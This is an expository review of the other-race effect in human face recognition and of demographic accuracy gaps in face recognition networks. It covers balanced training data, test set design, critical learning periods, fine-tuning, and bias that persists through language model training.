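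In the nine tests where researchers controlled the exposure, Singh et al. found a correlation of −0.38 between exposure and the other-race effect, which accounts for about 15% of the variation in the effect. This correlation is much stronger than the one for everyday contact, and the difference remained after accounting for the age of contact. These experiments are also better evidence of cause because the researchers decided who received the training. But the confidence interval was wide, from −0.56 to −0.17. Some of the tests also involved infants, so the figure is not an estimate of what training does for adults.

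More recent experiments have looked at what makes practice effective. In *Own- and other-race face learning in high and low variability* (2025), Kho, Keeble and colleagues showed participants ten photographs of each person they were to learn. For some people, all ten came from one interview video, while for others they came from different occasions, with different hair, lighting and backgrounds. Participants then saw new photographs and said whether each showed someone they had learned. The table gives their d′ scores, which measure how well they distinguished learned people from new ones. Guessing scores zero.

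| Participants | Faces | Similar photographs | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 white | White | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 96 white | Chinese | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| 95 Chinese Malaysian | Chinese | 0.79 | 1.72 |
| 95 Chinese Malaysian | White | 0.67 | 1.40 |

White and Chinese Malaysian participants both recognised Chinese and white faces better after seeing varied photographs, but the gap between own-race and other-race recognition did not shrink. White participants who had seen varied photographs of Chinese people recognised them about as well as they recognised white people from photographs that were similar to one another. Their gap was 0.52 with similar photographs and 0.63 with varied ones, which was not a significant change. Chinese Malaysian participants had a significant gap only with varied photographs, because they improved more with Chinese faces than with white ones.

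The benefit also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, participants judged whether a name matched a face, and varied photographs gave white participants no clear advantage with Chinese faces. Kho and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar Chinese names interfered. Both experiments tested recognition only of people whom participants had studied, so they do not show whether varied photographs of some Chinese people would help participants recognize others.

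What people do with the faces may matter as much as how many they see. For the experiment they presented as a conference poster in May 2026, Sanchez and colleagues invented several races of "alien" faces that varied in ways modelled on human groups. One set of participants learned to name 25 individuals from one race and to sort faces by whether they belonged to a second race. They later recognised faces of the first race better and faces of the second race worse. The participants had no childhood experience of either race and no social relations with either, so the two training tasks must have produced the difference. Extra exposure to the second race had made recognition worse because the task required participants to notice only what its members had in common.

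## Does equal training data give equal accuracy in face recognition?

Studies of contact leave some doubt about cause. Neural networks allow a more controlled test, because researchers can choose every face a network learns from. Since 2020, several teams have trained otherwise similar networks on different mixes of groups and compared their accuracy on each group. A network usually does much worse on a group that is missing from its training data. But training on equal numbers of faces from each group has rarely produced equal accuracy, and researchers disagree about why.

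### Exposure alone can create the effect

In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on white adult faces only. The training sets ranged from two photographs to 300,000. Each network judged 80 pairs of white faces and about as many pairs of Asian faces. Half the pairs showed one person and half showed two.

Guy and colleagues scored the networks by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

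| White faces in training | AUC for white pairs minus AUC for Asian pairs |
|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | 0.016 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.073 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.164 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.175 |

The first gap could be chance, but the others are too large for that. Training on white faces also improved accuracy on Asian faces, but more slowly than on white faces, so the gap widened. A similar gap opened between adult faces and babies' faces, reaching 0.191.

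These networks had no prejudices or social motives, so a learner can acquire something like the other-race effect without either. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that experience is the only cause in people.

All the networks in the experiment judged the same few face pairs, and the statistical tests counted each network as a separate observation. The results therefore show that the gap would recur with new networks, but are weaker evidence that it would recur with new faces. Guy and colleagues trained no networks on Asian faces, so the Asian pairs might have been harder.

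An older experiment addresses that doubt. In *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained one network on faces of 304 white people, another on 304 Asian people and a third on 152 of each. They then retrained only the last layer of each network to identify 200 new people, 100 of each race. As in O'Toole and colleagues' simulations, each single-race network was more accurate on the race it was trained on. The difference was 0.56 standard deviations for the white-trained network and 0.38 for the Asian-trained one.

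The network trained on both races had a gap of 0.16 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.258), and Tian and colleagues concluded that it had no bias. However, with 100 people per race, the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{1/100 + 1/100} \approx 0.14$, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.44. That range includes both zero and 0.38, the gap that counted as an other-race effect in the Asian-trained network. A true gap of 0.28 would reach significance only about half the time. The experiment therefore cannot show whether balancing removed the gap or only reduced it. Guy and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Akbari and Dobs in which training on both Asian and white faces substantially reduced the other-race effect.

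### What a missing group loses

Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, ran a larger version of this test. They used BUPT-BalancedFace, a public training set with 7,000 people in each of four categories (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). They trained 16 networks, one on each combination of the four groups and one more on a different dataset. They tested the networks on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a public set with thousands of face pairs from each group, where guessing would score 50%.

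| Faces tested | Trained on all four groups | Trained on the other three | Trained on this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.9% | 83.1% | 89.8% |
| Asian | 94.4% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| Caucasian | 97.0% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Indian | 95.5% | 92.1% | 88.4% |

Among the networks trained on a single group, the one trained on a given group was the most accurate on that group's faces. This is the other-race effect in its strict sense, and it held for all four groups. Leaving a group out of the training data also lowered accuracy on that group, by almost 12 points for African faces but only about three for Indian ones. Kolla and Savadamuthu attribute the difference partly to how much the groups resemble each other. In their measurements, African faces were the least similar to the other groups, so a network could learn less about them from photographs of the other groups.

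Face recognition was more accurate on Indian faces after training on 21,000 people from other groups than after training on 7,000 Indian people. This fits the group learning curve, in which part of a group's error falls as data from any group is added. Kolla and Savadamuthu did not hold the total number of photographs constant, so the comparison favours larger sets, but it shows how much a group can gain from faces outside it.

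### Equal numbers, unequal results

A network trained on data with all four groups in equal numbers was still 2.6 points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on Asian ones. Kolla and Savadamuthu compared this network with one trained on MS1MV3, a web-scraped dataset that is 76.3% Caucasian and 2.6% Indian.

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 1.25 million images | 94.9% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 95.5% |
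| Unbalanced, about 5 million images | 96.8% | 96.4% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 2.6 points with both training sets, and every group did better with the larger, unbalanced set. Accuracy on Indian faces rose by almost two points, although the unbalanced set had about 130,000 images of them (2.6% of five million), less than half the number in the balanced set. But the relative gap in error rates was wider with the unbalanced set, where Asian faces had 3.7 times the error rate of Caucasian faces, compared with 1.9 times after balanced training.

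That comparison changes the size of the dataset as well as its mix. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) kept the size fixed in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. They trained networks on 89 mixtures of the same four groups, and every mixture had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. They measured unevenness by the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is the average squared distance from their mean. The table shows results for networks trained on four of the mixtures with a method called ArcFace.

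| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% each of the rest | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |
| 75% African, 25% Caucasian | 78.7% | 73.6% | 82.3% | 77.8% | 78.1% | 9.6 |

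Gwilliam and colleagues put most emphasis on the mix with a 30% African share, which gave more even results than equal shares at the same average accuracy, but this result is fragile. African accuracy rose by 1.3 points and Caucasian accuracy fell by 1.4, so the change was largely a trade between the two groups. As the African share rose from 26.7% to 28.3% to 30%, the variance between groups went from 10.4 to 12.2 to 8.2. Such different variances from similar mixtures suggest that chance played a large part. With a second training method, the 30% mix was no more even than equal shares (a variance of 11.0 against 10.9).

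The mix with the lowest variance, 25% African and 75% Asian people, levelled accuracy down. The four groups' accuracies were within two points of one another, but all were lower than with equal shares. Accuracy fell by more than eight points for Caucasian faces, and by one and a half points even for Asian faces, although the training data had three times as many Asian people. A developer who looked only at the variance would choose this network.

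The last mix in the table is the strongest evidence against equal shares. It contained no Asian or Indian people, yet accuracy was higher than with equal shares for all four groups, including Asian and Indian people. The second training method gave the same result. The number of people from each group cannot explain this, so the cause may be the photographs themselves.

### Men and women

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks using two datasets, three training objectives and seven mixes of men and women. They set the threshold so that a network would wrongly match one in 100,000 pairs of images of different people, then measured the share of same-person pairs it accepted. After balanced training, this share was higher for men in 22 of 24 comparisons and higher for women in one. In the remaining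 comparison the shares were equal, but the network accepted only 0.01% of same-person pairs for each sex.

The most accurate combination of dataset and objective gave these results on mugshot-style photographs of white people. Every training set had the same number of people and photographs.

| Women in the training set | Men's pairs accepted | Women's pairs accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 |
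| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 |

Accuracy on women rose 2.5 points when their share of the training data went from zero to half, but only another 0.26 when it went from half to all. Between 50% and 75%, the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy on men fell 0.65 points, while accuracy on women rose 0.12. Equal accuracy would require a share somewhere above 75%, and would come almost entirely from lower accuracy on men. Unequal error floors would produce this pattern, although the images of men removed from the training set might also have helped the network recognise women.

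On all four of the test sets that Albiero and colleagues used, this combination had its smallest gap with 75% women. (The paper's abstract says that a training set with more men minimises the gap, which does not match its results for the best networks.)

Dropping men to balance the dataset did not help women here either. When Albiero and colleagues cut the number of men from 59,563 to 22,499, to match the number of women, acceptance on the same photographs fell from 99.81% to 99.65% for men and from 99.39% to 99.09% for women. With a simpler training objective, the same cut raised acceptance from 91.55% to 95.04% for men and from 83.07% to 88.42% for women. A balancing method that works on a weak network may therefore fail on a strong one.

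### Unequal tests

Some of the remaining gaps may come from the tests. RFW has the same number of pairs from each group, but Linghu and colleagues note that its different-person pairs are the hardest ones within each group. The hardest pairs of Asian faces may not be as hard as the hardest pairs of Caucasian faces. The groups also differ in their share of women, which Kolla and Savadamuthu estimate at 1.6% in the African part of RFW and between 25% and 32% in the other parts. Since networks usually recognise men more accurately, the low share of women probably raises the scores for African faces and hides part of their disadvantage.

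Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, argue that the numbers of people and photographs are the wrong things to equalise in a test set. When they varied these numbers in samples from one collection, the similarity scores hardly changed. Pose, brightness and image quality affect the scores, but existing balanced test sets did not control for them. So Wu and Bowyer built a test set of mostly frontal, well-lit, good-quality photographs. They compared it with Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), an earlier set drawn from the same source, at the threshold where white men had a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

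| Group | False match rate relative to white men, BFW | Same, controlled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 8 times | 2.4 times |
| Black men | 16 times | 5 times |
| Black women | 36 times | 30 times |
| Asian men | 23 times | 10 times |
| Asian women | 53 times | 16 times |

Better photographs cut most of these ratios by more than half but left all of them well above 1. They made little difference for Black women. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* reported compatible results in 2026. The direction of the bias was the same in its tests on synthetic and real faces, but the size of the bias depended on image quality and on the program that generated the synthetic faces.

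Kolla and Savadamuthu measured accuracy with the best threshold for each group, which favors an unbalanced network. To give each group a false match rate of 0.1%, the balanced network needed similar thresholds for all four groups, while the network trained on MS1MV3 needed a noticeably different one for Caucasian faces. With a single threshold for everyone, the balanced network should have had more even false match rates, so balancing may have achieved more than the identical 2.6-point gaps show.

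Most of these experiments concern verification, in which a system compares two photographs. In identification, a system searches a gallery of many people. Wu and Bowyer point out that the number of people and photographs in the test set does affect accuracy in identification, so a balanced training set could still give uneven results if the gallery held more of one group.

### Unequal photographs

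Training photographs also differ in quality between groups. Kolla and Savadamuthu scored the images in BUPT-BalancedFace with an automatic quality measure. African faces had the highest average score, 71.6, and Asian faces the lowest, 66.6. They suggest that the higher quality is one reason networks trained on African faces did comparatively well on other groups. They also warn that the quality measure could be biased.

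Differences in framing between the training and test photographs could explain the oddest results from Gwilliam and colleagues. Their network trained only on Asian faces scored 71.8% on Asian faces, while the one trained only on Caucasian faces scored 76.4% on the same test. Kolla and Savadamuthu used the same training and test collections and found the opposite, with the Asian-trained network scoring 89.2% and the Caucasian-trained one 77.7%. Gwilliam and colleagues had noticed that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, while African and Caucasian faces were framed alike in both. Kolla and Savadamuthu used software to crop and align every face, which would remove most of that mismatch. If framing was the cause, most of the photographs of Asian people added to the 2021 mixtures did little to prepare the network for the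 test.

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes two experiments by Krishnapriya and colleagues that found little sign that darker skin causes false matches. Using photographs of African American men, they compared the different-person pairs most likely to cause false matches with pairs that had typical similarity scores. If darker skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the first set, but the range of skin tones was almost the same in both, even after the researchers corrected the colours. The tests covered one group of men in fairly controlled photographs, so they leave open whether lighting causes other errors elsewhere.

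Hair may partly explain why face recognition is less accurate for women. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that the network rated pairs of different women as more similar than pairs of different men, and two photographs of the same woman as less similar than two of the same man. The difference persisted when they kept only neutral expressions, only level poses or only uncovered foreheads, and when they trained a network from scratch on equal numbers of men and women.

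Wu and Bowyer matched photographs of men and women by the area of visible face, which is usually smaller for women. This narrowed the gap between the sexes in same-person scores by 24% on average, and by 45% for Asian people. When they also removed men with facial hair, the gap widened again, and for Black and Indian people it became larger than the original gap. Beards change between photographs, so they may make men harder to match and hide part of the advantage men would otherwise have. The results for different-person pairs were inconsistent. Still, if hair covers useful parts of a face, adding more photographs of women to the training set may not make up for the missing information.

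### People, photographs and categories

Researchers also disagree about whether developers should count photographs or people. Ten thousand photographs could show 50 people 200 times each or 1,000 people ten times each. Guy and colleagues compared five such combinations and saw no clear trend. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each group and ten photographs per person, then added 12,500 photographs to one group at a time. Adding five more photographs of each existing person nearly always raised accuracy more than adding 1,250 new people with ten photographs each. Groups with the same number of people can therefore have quite different amounts of useful training data if the number of photographs per person differs.

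Grouping people only by race or only by sex hides other differences. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, Wu and Bowyer's most accurate network correctly matched 90.0% of same-person pairs for Asian women and 96.8% for Asian men. The rate was also lower for white women (95.8%) than for white men (98.8%), but it was slightly higher for Black and Indian women than for Black and Indian men. A developer who balanced the training data by race or by sex might never notice that the network had the lowest match rate for Asian women.

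Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balacing Beyond Discrete Categories*, take the criticism of categories further. They argue that the people in one category do not contribute equally to what a network learns about it, so equal numbers of people are not real balance. Their alternative gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1 for each of the four groups in BUPT-BalancedFace. A classifier produces the scores, and a person's score is the average over their photographs. The simplest of their three methods then works as follows:

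1. Average the scores of the people in each group for that group's own label.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Remove the person in it with the lowest score, and repeat.

The counts become unequal as the averages become more alike. For example, none of the first 3,500 people the method removed were from the Asian group. A second method adds up a person's scores instead of averaging them, so it tends to keep people with many photographs.

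Neto and colleagues trained more than 65 networks to test the idea. They first removed half the people in one group and left the other groups unchanged. When they kept the highest-scoring half of the African group, accuracy on African faces was 92.8%, close to the 93.4% with everyone included. It was 91.9% with a random half and 90.0% with the lowest-scoring half. The choice of half made less difference for Indian faces, almost none for Caucasian faces, and none for Asian faces (93.0% each time). So only the results for the African group strongly support the claim that some people contribute much more than others.

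They then compared their methods with random removal, which keeps the numbers about equal.

| People in training | How Neto and colleagues chose them | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28,000 | Everyone | 96.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
| 24,500 | At random | 96.3% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| 24,500 | By summed scores | 96.2% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
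| 14,000 | At random | 93.8% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| 14,000 | By average scores | 92.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 91.0% | 91.8% |

With 24,500 people, the new method kept the average accuracy of the full dataset and narrowed the gap between Caucasian and African faces from 3.3 points to 2.2. Accuracy rose 0.6 points for African faces and fell 0.5 for Caucasian faces, which is a fairly good trade given that the smaller dataset takes less computation to train on. Choosing 14,000 people by average score gave the most even result, but accuracy was lower for every group than with the full dataset, by 4.7 points for Caucasian faces and 2.4 for African faces.

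The scores also depend on the old categories, which weakens the argument. Neto and colleagues trained the classifier on the dataset's four labels, and they acknowledge that a high score means only that an image is easy to sort into its category. Removing low-scoring images may discard people of mixed ancestry, who are hard to classify this way. RFW uses the same four categories, so the test might not show whether the new networks make more mistakes on such people.

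Another recent approach is to generate artificial faces, because suitable photographs are scarce. *SynthFaces* (2026) describes a large set of them, balanced across demographic groups. It measures unevenness by dividing the miss rate of the worst-served group by that of the best-served group, so 1 means equality. Over five tests, a network trained on SynthFaces had an average ratio of 1.097, compared with 1.531 for one trained on a rival set of artificial faces, and it had the lowest ratio in four of the five. But it was also less accurate overall, and a ratio can fall because errors rise for everyone. For example, miss rates of 2% and 3% give a ratio of 1.5, while 20% and 22% give 1.1. So the ratios alone don't show whether the balanced faces helped the worst-served group.

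### The effect of the network

All these comparisons change the data and keep the network more or less fixed. Dooley and colleagues did the opposite in 2023. According to Neto and colleagues, Dooley's team suspected that a network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections, could itself cause bias. They built an automatic search for the architecture and training settings that would minimise that bias. They concluded, in the words of their paper's subtitle, that fairer architectures make for fairer face recognition.

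In apparent contrast, Gwilliam and colleagues trained four kinds of network on one group at a time and found that the training data affected the results much more than the kind of network did. When they trained on Asian faces and tested on African ones, for example, all four scored between 56% and 59%. But to make the comparison fair, all four shared a 50-layer design and differed mainly in their training objective. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the wider range of designs that a search like Dooley and colleagues' could explore.

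Network depth does change the gap. Wu and Bowyer tested a 50-layer and a 100-layer network trained on the same data with the same objective. The 50-layer network missed 18.8% of same-person pairs for Asian women and 7.0% for Asian men, while the 100-layer network missed 10.0% and 3.2%. The gap shrank from 11.8 points to 6.8, but the ratio of women's miss rate to men's rose from 2.7 to 3.1 because the deeper network removed a larger fraction of the men's errors.

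## Can later training undo what a network learned first?

Developers often discover only after training a network that it makes more errors on one group than on another. Starting again is expensive, so they usually continue training with more examples of the group with more errors. This can help less than they hoped if the network has become worse at learning, keeps a bias from its earlier training, or forgets the other group's faces as it learns the new ones.

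### Blurred images and the timing of the correction

Children who have cataracts early in life may never regain normal sight in the affected eye, even after surgery. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar sensitive period in networks. They used CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs of objects in ten categories, and proceeded as follows:

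1. Shrink every photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarge it again, which blurs it.
2. Train a network on the blurred photographs for a chosen number of epochs, or passes through the data.
3. Switch to the sharp originals and train for another 160 epochs.

Every network saw the same number of sharp photographs, so a shortage of good data cannot explain differences in their final accuracy. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp photographs, and its error was up to three times as high. When the researchers blurred the images for 40 epochs at different points in training, the damage was greatest at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly. The same blur late in training did little or no harm.

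Some drastic changes to the early training data did no lasting harm. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs or shuffled category labels recovered soon after the researchers corrected the data. Replacing the photographs with random noise did some damage, but less than blurring them. Achille and colleagues argue that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred images that photographs contain no fine detail. Upside-down photographs still have detail, so the early layers learn useful features from them.

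It is unclear which of these deficits a missing group resembles. A training set without group B still contains sharp faces, and the edges and textures a network learns from them are useful for any face. In this respect the gap is like the upside-down photographs, and later training should repair it. But on the face-space account, a network trained only on A gives little weight to the features that distinguish B's members. That is more like blur, because the network has learned to ignore information it will need later. Achille and colleagues did not test a missing group, so their results are consistent with either prediction.

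### Competition between features

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, showed that a sensitive period does not depend on the complications of modern networks. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Theirs had two parallel pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs add up. Suppose that a pathway has $D$ layers, and that for a particular feature every layer has the same weight, $u$ in one pathway and $v$ in the other. Apart from a constant that sets the speed, $u$ then changes at the rate

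$$\frac{du}{dt} = u^{D-1}\,\big(s - u^D - v^D\big)$$

Here $s$ is the strength the feature should have in the output, and $u^D$ and $v^D$ are the two pathways' contributions to it. The bracket is the remaining error, which both pathways share. If the researchers block the second pathway early in training, the first grows until the error is zero, so the second has nothing left to learn when they unblock it. Blocking it late makes no difference, because both pathways have already learned their part.

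Pathways compete more strongly in deeper networks. If $u$ is twice $v$, $u$ grows twice as fast as $v$ in a two-layer network but eight times as fast in a four-layer one. In a four-layer simulation, when one pathway was blocked for the first 150 epochs, the other ended up with every feature. Blocking the same pathway from epoch 750 to epoch 900 had almost no effect.

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that depth and the structure of the data are enough to produce a sensitive period. They also found that training on one task could damage performance on the next if unreliable features from the first explained the second's training data well enough. Something similar could happen with a missing group. If features learned from A fit a small set of B's photographs well enough, the error on those photographs will stop falling before the network has learned features that work on new members of B.

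### Resetting the learning rate

The lasting loss comes partly from how developers train networks. They usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, as training goes on. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. After 100 epochs the rate is about 0.005, so sharp photographs introduced then can change the network only slowly. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when training switched to sharp photographs greatly reduced the loss. Achille and colleagues had also found a loss with a constant learning rate, so a falling rate cannot be the only cause. Pawlak suggests that a constant rate can also be too low to move a network away from its first solution.

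In another experiment, Pawlak first trained networks on only 1,000 of the 50,000 training photographs, then on all of them. Without a reset, this did more lasting damage than starting with the blurred or otherwise corrupted images, but a reset eliminated the loss completely. This suggests a reset might also help when groups were missing from early training, since a training set without them is also a narrow sample of the full data.

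In a third, less encouraging experiment, Pawlak corrupted the early photographs in only some of the ten categories, which is closer to a deficit that affects one group. After training on clean data, the networks still tended to confuse the affected categories with others. When half the categories had been corrupted, the networks often mistook members of that half for members of the clean half and vice versa, but they did not confuse the clean categories with one another. Pawlak concludes that such deficits are harder to detect and respond less to a reset. Pawlak supports this with charts of which categories the networks confused, but does not give error rates to show how much less a reset helped.

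This suggests raising the learning rate again when data arrive for a group that was missing early, and measuring that group's errors separately, because overall accuracy can recover while the group's accuracy does not. A higher rate also changes more of what the network has already learned, so the developer needs to check for errors on the other groups too.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

Many developers download a network that someone else pretrained and fine-tune it on a small dataset of their own. This raises the question of whether biases from pretraining remain after fine-tuning.

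Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one network to classify photographs of celebrities by gender, and three control networks to recognise other attributes, such as hats. They then fine-tuned each network to detect one of 11 new attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the network labels as having it. With 1,024 fine-tuning photographs, the gender-trained network was more biased than the controls on four of the 11 attributes. More data removed the difference. This took roughly 512 photographs for earrings, the least affected of the four, and roughly 4,096 for bags under the eyes, the most affected.

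Those photographs were an ordinary sample. Deliberately choosing which photographs to use also reduced bias, without a larger dataset. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. Wang and Russakovsky left the test photographs unchanged but raised women's share in the 1,024 fine-tuning photographs. AUC here measures how well the network separates people with bags under their eyes from people without them.

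| Women's share of people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data | AUC | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Reweighting the existing photographs to imitate the 40% share helped less, leaving a gap of 17 points.

Wang and Russakovsky also tested a case closer to that of a group missing from the pretraining data. They treated pairs of attributes as two forms of one category, for example blond and brown hair as forms of "light hair". One network had seen only the first form in pretraining, and another only the second. When they fine-tuned both on data in which the second form made up 10% of the category's examples, the first network did worse on the second form. They then raised that form's share to 30% for the first network alone. With 128 photographs, this brought it level with the other network in six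 of 12 pairs, and with 1,024 photographs in eight of 12. Examples added in fine-tuning can therefore often make up for those missing from pretraining, but in this test even tripling their share was sometimes not enough.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They planted a bias by adding a small yellow square to some photographs of dogs in the pretraining data. After fine-tuning on data without any squares, adding one to a test image still made the networks misclassify it more often. A simple model explains why. Take a classifier that multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and converts the total into a probability $p$ that the answer is yes. If the correct label is $y$ (1 for yes, 0 for no), each training step changes the weight in proportion to

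$$(y - p)\,x_i$$

If $x_i$ represents the yellow square, it is zero in every fine-tuning image, so its weight never changes. Data that lack a bias can therefore leave it in place, and removing the bias requires examples that contradict it. In another of Salman and colleagues' experiments, the dogs in the pretraining photographs always appeared with people and the cats never did. Fine-tuning on photographs without people left the network highly sensitive to whether a person was present.

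Salman and colleagues then added yellow squares at random to the fine-tuning images, so that the squares no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they retrained all the layers, but not when they froze every layer except the last. Wang and Russakovsky, who always retrained all the layers, think freezing probably explains why the two studies disagree.

It cannot be the whole explanation, because Salman and colleagues also found a bias that remained after they retrained every layer. They pretrained a network to distinguish old faces from young ones, using data in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 faces with equal numbers of young men, young women, old men and old women. The network still relied on gender more than one pretrained on balanced data did.

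Two other differences between the studies could matter. Salman and colleagues used the same task in both stages, so their network began fine-tuning with a biased solution that already worked fairly well. They also report only one learning rate for fine-tuning on faces, whereas Wang and Russakovsky searched for a good one. Pawlak's results suggest that the learning rate affects how much a network can change. Neither study tested these explanations.

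### Early and late training in language models

Large language models first learn from a vast body of text in pretraining, and developers then adjust them in post-training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 saved versions of these models from different points in training. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians lazy, than to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In a model with a billion parameters, this preference rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly stable through post-training. Because the study measured a preference for stereotypes, it is only indirect evidence about whether models make more errors on some groups than on others.

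*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) also points to pretraining. It compares models after swapping the datasets used to teach them to follow instructions, and reports that their cognitive biases depended more on the pretrained model they came from than on the instruction data. Prompting a finished model is no more dependable. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), researchers at Apple tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

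Yahia and colleagues infer that effective debiasing must happen during pretraining. Their evidence does not establish this, because ordinary post-training is not designed to remove stereotypes. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) also reports that ordinary fine-tuning leaves these biases in place, but it describes a targeted method that greatly reduces them in a few hundred training steps. The method's changes to a pretrained model also worked when the researchers added them to fine-tuned versions of that model.

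How well later training corrects a bias may depend on how ingrained the bias is. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They called a preference deep if it survived rewording of the question, and shallow if it did not. Deep preferences came from pretraining more often than shallow ones did. Further fine-tuning reduced deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. However, shallow preferences were more than twice as common to begin with, so there was more room to reduce them.

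Early training may also make a model worse at learning something new, which is a separate problem from an old bias persisting. The effect may depend on the model's size. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, first trained simple image networks on random labels and then mainly on correct ones. Small networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had correct labels from the start, but in large networks the difference almost disappeared. The large networks relied less on the units that had been most active in the first stage, perhaps because they had other units available.

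Harwani and Zheng found that later training did not fully undo the effects of early training in language models with 100 million to a billion parameters, where larger models were trained on more data. Models that spent the first half of training on German, Finnish, computer code or mathematics were worse at predicting English text at the end than models that began with English, although English made up three-quarters of the second half for both. The English-first models also saw more English overall (87.5% of their training, compared with 37.5% for the others), so the order of training may not explain the whole difference. Harwani and Zheng judged each half long enough for learning to level off, which makes quantity a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

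As a remedy, they also tried replacing 30% of the steps throughout training with English examples that would normally have come later. This reduced the loss on English and improved average performance across both kinds of data. It also raised the English share of training from 37.5% to about 56%, so part of the gain in English may have come from more training on English. Still, the result is evidence for mixing in some of B's data from the start rather than saving it all for the end.

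Results from speech networks are more hopeful. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one language and then switched them abruptly to another to imitate international adoption, without lowering the learning rate late in training. A network that switched from German to French reached 93.6% accuracy in predicting the next piece of a French transcript, compared with 93.7% for a network trained only on French for the same total number of steps. Starting French late therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, but the first stage was short and ended well before the network had finished learning German.

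Repeated switching may be more harmful. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes small language models that cycled through eight languages and eventually learned them less well.

### Forgetting and replay

Within 4,000 steps of the switch to French, the network's accuracy in German had fallen to 25.9%, about what it scored when the researchers shuffled the audio to make it useless. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in text models, which learn a second language readily but forget the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

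Later training can undo earlier learning because training reduces the error only on the examples it uses. Suppose a network has one adjustable weight $w$, and its error is $(w-1)^2$ on group A and $(w-3)^2$ on group B. Training on A sets $w$ to 1, which gives an error of 0 on A and 4 on B. Further training on B alone moves $w$ to 3, which gives an error of 4 on A and 0 on B. Training on both groups equally sets $w$ to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A larger network might have enough weights to fit both groups without that compromise, but training on B alone would do nothing to preserve what it had learned about A.

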